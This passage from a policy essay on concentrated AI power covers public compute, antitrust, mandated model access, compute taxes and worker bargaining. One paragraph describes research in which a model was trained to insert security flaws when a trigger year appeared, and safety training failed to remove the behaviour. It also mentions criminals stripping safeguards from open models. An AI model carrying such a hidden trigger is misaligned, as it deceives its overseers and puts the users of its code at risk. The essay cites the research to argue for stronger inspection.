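The chip shortage of 2026 weakens this objection, because a public operator could easily have found tenants that spring. But the most eager tenants might have been OpenAI and Anthropic, and renting to them would not spread compute more widely.

Access to the chips depends partly on who pays for them. Under the funding plan described by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, EuroHPC would pay 17% of a gigafactory's construction cost, national governments another 17%, and a private consortium the other 66% plus the running costs. Lockwood thinks this looks more like a subsidy for business than a public resource. A government could meet its share by promising to buy computing time, so on a €4 billion site it would be a customer for €680 million of computing time instead of an owner.

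Even under full public ownership, someone would still decide who gets to use the compute. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that public compute moves the power to refuse access from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. It suggests combining public compute with open-weight models, because a public data centre that only serves a company's closed model depends on that company, and people without chips can do little with an open-weight model.

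Public compute can be worthwhile without matching OpenAI's. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* sets the lower standard of giving universities and public-interest researchers enough to test companies' claims and develop alternatives. Testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so a few thousand H100s could support a lot of independent research. But researchers would also need the developer's permission to test closed models.

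Carvalho wants democratic countries outside the United States to go further and develop their own advanced AI. He compares this with Britain and France building nuclear weapons, which made them less dependent on their American ally. It would also be harder for one cyberattack to disable several countries' AI if their systems were different. But the gigafactories will run on American chips, so the United States could still limit their growth by restricting exports.

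### Competition policy

Public compute adds a new supplier, while competition policy tries to stop the existing ones from combining or shutting others out. Since the 1970s and 1980s, regulators have mostly asked whether a deal would harm consumers, for instance by raising prices. Carvalho thinks this test is too narrow for AI. When the American phone companies Sprint and T-Mobile merged in 2020, the worst likely result was more expensive phone contracts, but a merger of AI companies could create a firm powerful enough to threaten democracy.

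He wants to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law. Senator John Sherman, the main author of the 1890 act, argued that people who would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over the necessities of life.

This would require new ways to measure power. Regulators now use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

> HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

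Four companies with 25% of a market each give an index of 2,500. If two of them merge, it rises to 3,750, which regulators treat as a sign that competition may suffer. If one of the four instead buys the cloud company that supplies the other three, the index doesn't change, because no two companies in the same market have merged. But the buyer could now cut off its rivals' compute.

Carvalho suggests also measuring how much of the economy one person controls through chains of ownership. Suppose someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The first buyer would control companies with a combined value of $300 billion but would be entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

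Competition authorities have been cautious about intervening in deals between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for rivals to get compute, but did not challenge them. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI fell short of the control needed for a merger investigation.

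The US Justice Department initially wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, in a case about Google's search monopoly, but dropped the demand in March 2025. That September the judge banned Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Search and its Gemini app, but let it keep its Chrome browser. In November the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the EU's stricter rules for digital gatekeepers.

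Companies can also get much of what they want from a competitor without buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the chip start-up Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and other staff, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq formally remained a separate company.

Stricter rules on partnerships could backfire, because Anthropic might not have reached the frontier without money and chips from Amazon and Google. A ban on exclusive supply would be less risky than a ban on investment. The OECD advises regulators to scrutinise partnerships that lock customers in and to make switching between systems easier. It warns that acting early may discourage innovation, but that waiting may leave a few companies too entrenched to challenge.

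Carvalho expects lobbying by AI companies to be the main obstacle to a tougher policy. He thinks the public may have to rely on one part of the elite opposing another, as when Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing sides in the midterms. But they disagreed about safety rules, and neither side was campaigning to break up AI companies.

### Rules on access to models

Cotra proposes a more direct rule, which would require the leading developers to sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from building a secret lead by keeping its best AI to itself. Governments and competitors could buy the same model and use it to defend themselves.

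The rule would need limits on price and quantity. Otherwise a developer could charge a price nobody would pay, or offer customers 1% of its capacity and use the other 99% itself. Even on equal terms, the customers with the most money could run the most agents.

It would also have forced Anthropic to choose between selling Mythos, its restricted hacking model, to everyone and not using it at all. Not using it might sometimes be the right choice, because a model that is too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to use in the company's own research. But a total ban would prevent useful work such as repairing software. A weaker version could let a developer refuse dangerous customers, as long as an outside body approved the criteria for refusing them and as long as the government and some competitors had access.

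Cotra also proposes that developers train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. An agent would then refuse to help its developer rig an election. This could stop a company's economic advantage from turning into control of a government, though it wouldn't make compute cheaper.

Someone still has to decide which laws a model should follow and what they require. A model that obeyed every law of a dictatorship would help the dictator, and even in a democracy a president can issue an order that courts later find illegal. Developers would have to decide in advance whether the model should obey such an order, refuse it or wait for a court to rule.

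Cotra wants a third party to check compliance with both rules. Inspectors can check the first by comparing the models a company runs with the models it sells. A secret loyalty is much harder to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. An inspector who didn't know what would trigger a hidden loyalty could test a model for months without seeing it, so inspectors would also need to examine how the company trained it.

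Open-weight release spreads AI's gains furthest, because outsiders can inspect and adapt the model or sell access to it themselves. The OECD says open models reduce costs for new companies, put pressure on prices and make users less dependent on a few suppliers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models were four months behind the best closed models, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025.

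The main objection to open models is that criminals can remove their safeguards, and developers can't withdraw the models from them. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, so software makers have about half a year to repair the flaws a new closed model can find before anyone can download a model with similar skills. The supply of open models also depends on companies choosing to release them, and a company that gives its models away to win customers may stop once it has won them.

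### Public funds, taxes and shares of compute

A government could also share out the money from AI without changing who controls it. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. A national fund would distribute shares and cash to every adult. After ten years, citizens who kept their shares would own about a fifth of each company. They would have a say in how the companies were run only if the shares had votes, and even then founders such as Zuckerberg could outvote them.

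Governments already own shares in technology companies. The US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The Intel stake and Norway's oil fund both show that a state can own part of an industry without running it. Keeping the state out of management protects companies from political interference, but it means public ownership doesn't automatically bring public control.

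A tax on profits would raise little if competition kept profits low. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four companies take in $10 trillion each but keep only 1% of it as profit. A 50% tax on those profits would raise $200 billion, or about $590 for each of today's 340 million Americans. Competition policy and profit taxes therefore partly work against each other, though customers would gain from lower prices.

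Governments could tax compute directly, so that the revenue would not depend on companies' profits. If the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 ran all year, a tax of $0.20 an hour on each would raise about $28 billion. The American share, at 72%, would be about $60 per American. The tax would be hard to evade, but companies could build their next data centres in another country. Universities and start-ups would need an exemption, or the tax would make compute even less affordable for them.

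Altman has also suggested giving everyone a share of compute, which they could use, sell or donate. If governments set aside a tenth of the capacity that Epoch AI expects through 2027, each person in the world would get 36 seconds to three minutes of a frontier agent's time a day. Most people would probably sell such a small share, perhaps back to the company that supplied it, and the scheme would become another form of basic income.

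People could do more with their shares if they pooled them. A union with a million members would have 400 to 2,000 agents working around the clock, enough to check every member's contract or follow every bill in parliament. But the union would keep these agents only as long as the data centre's owner or the government honoured the shares.

Any income is vulnerable in this way if its recipients have no leverage over whoever pays it. Carvalho argues that people who expect AI to pay for a life of leisure assume democratic institutions will survive the change, and that without those institutions the elite will have no reason to keep paying. Payments can shrink even in a democracy. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. His successor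 won the next election after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature mostly refused. Alaskans' votes may have stopped politicians from abolishing the dividend, but they didn't protect the full amount.

An unconditional income could strengthen people politically while employers still need them. Strikers who receive $1,000 a month can hold out longer, and workers who are less afraid of being fired are more likely to join a union. The same payment gives no leverage to someone whose work has no value to employers, so its political benefits depend on it starting before automation has gone very far.

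### Worker organisation

*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes using workers' leverage while they still have it. Employers would have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. Unions would get new bargaining rights, and workers would get seats on company boards.

Some unions have bargained successfully over AI and automation. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that lets studios use AI but doesn't let them force writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers when material they are given was generated by AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024 and then won a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. In both cases, employers couldn't yet do the work without the strikers.

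These agreements also show the limits of bargaining. Contracts expire, and by 2030 a port operator may need fewer dockworkers and have less to fear from another strike. Unions bargain mainly for existing members, who may accept automation if the employer promises to cut jobs only by not replacing people who leave. Younger workers who would have applied for those jobs have no vote on the deal.

Legally required board seats for workers might last longer than rights won in a contract, because a company can't remove them when the contract ends. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board. But the chair, whom shareholders effectively choose, can break a tie. So workers learn about plans early and can argue for changes, but they can't block automation if the shareholders' side stays united.

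IPPR also proposes a levy to help people who change jobs often or have no regular workplace. It would pay into a "portable benefits wallet" that workers could spend on union membership, training or legal help. This could fund organising among freelancers who have no common employer to strike against. But if employers paid the levy on wages, it would make employing people slightly more expensive relative to using machines.

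*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* combines worker participation with competition policy because a company may not understand the AI it uses on its staff. If a supplier keeps secret how a hiring or scheduling system works, an employer can agree to negotiate about the system and still be unable to explain the system's decisions. Workers would then need a right to information from the supplier too.

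### Does spreading power also spread danger?

The remedies that give more people powerful AI also give it to more people who might misuse it. Suppose that each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster through misuse, theft or an accident. With *n* independent organisations:

> Chance of at least one disaster a year = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is about 4% with four organisations and 40% with 50. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores that more organisations with good AI might also improve defences. Defenders can repair software once they know about a flaw, but they can't quickly vaccinate a population against a new virus. The case for wide access is therefore stronger for AI that could help with hacking than for AI that could help make biological weapons, and stronger still for the legal, medical and political help that most people want from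 AI.

Cotra's rule on selling internal models could also leave the leading developer less time to test its models. Competitors could distil the best model as soon as its developer began using it, which could shorten the developer's lead. A developer with a six-month lead can test a model for several months and still be first, but the same tests would put a developer with a one-month lead behind.

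Keeping the best AI in a few hands makes supervision easier. A regulator can put inspectors in four companies but would struggle with 400, and can't recall an open-weight model once it is released. But concentration also makes abuse easier. A president who wants AI to favour his party needs the cooperation of only a few chief executives, and the inspectors may not object if their regulator answers to him.

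This conflict doesn't affect every remedy. A tax on AI profits, a union contract or a model that refuses illegal orders doesn't make it easier for anyone to make a virus. Governments could also make safe uses widely available while restricting a few dangerous abilities to people with a good reason to use them. They would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, and a developer could exaggerate the danger to keep competitors out.

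Carvalho proposes that countries choose some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. That would spread this kind of decision more widely without spreading the technology. Someone chosen at random has no campaign to fund, so an AI company can't win favour by donating to one. Ireland has used a similar method to advise its parliament. A citizens' assembly chosen largely at random recommended the change to the country's abortion law that voters approved in 2018.

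Randomly chosen members may know little about AI, and voters can't remove them for doing badly. Carvalho accepts these drawbacks because he expects future governments to have plenty of expert advice from AI and to be at greater risk of serving only a small elite. But if that advice came from a model that one of the AI companies had trained, the company could influence members without donating anything.
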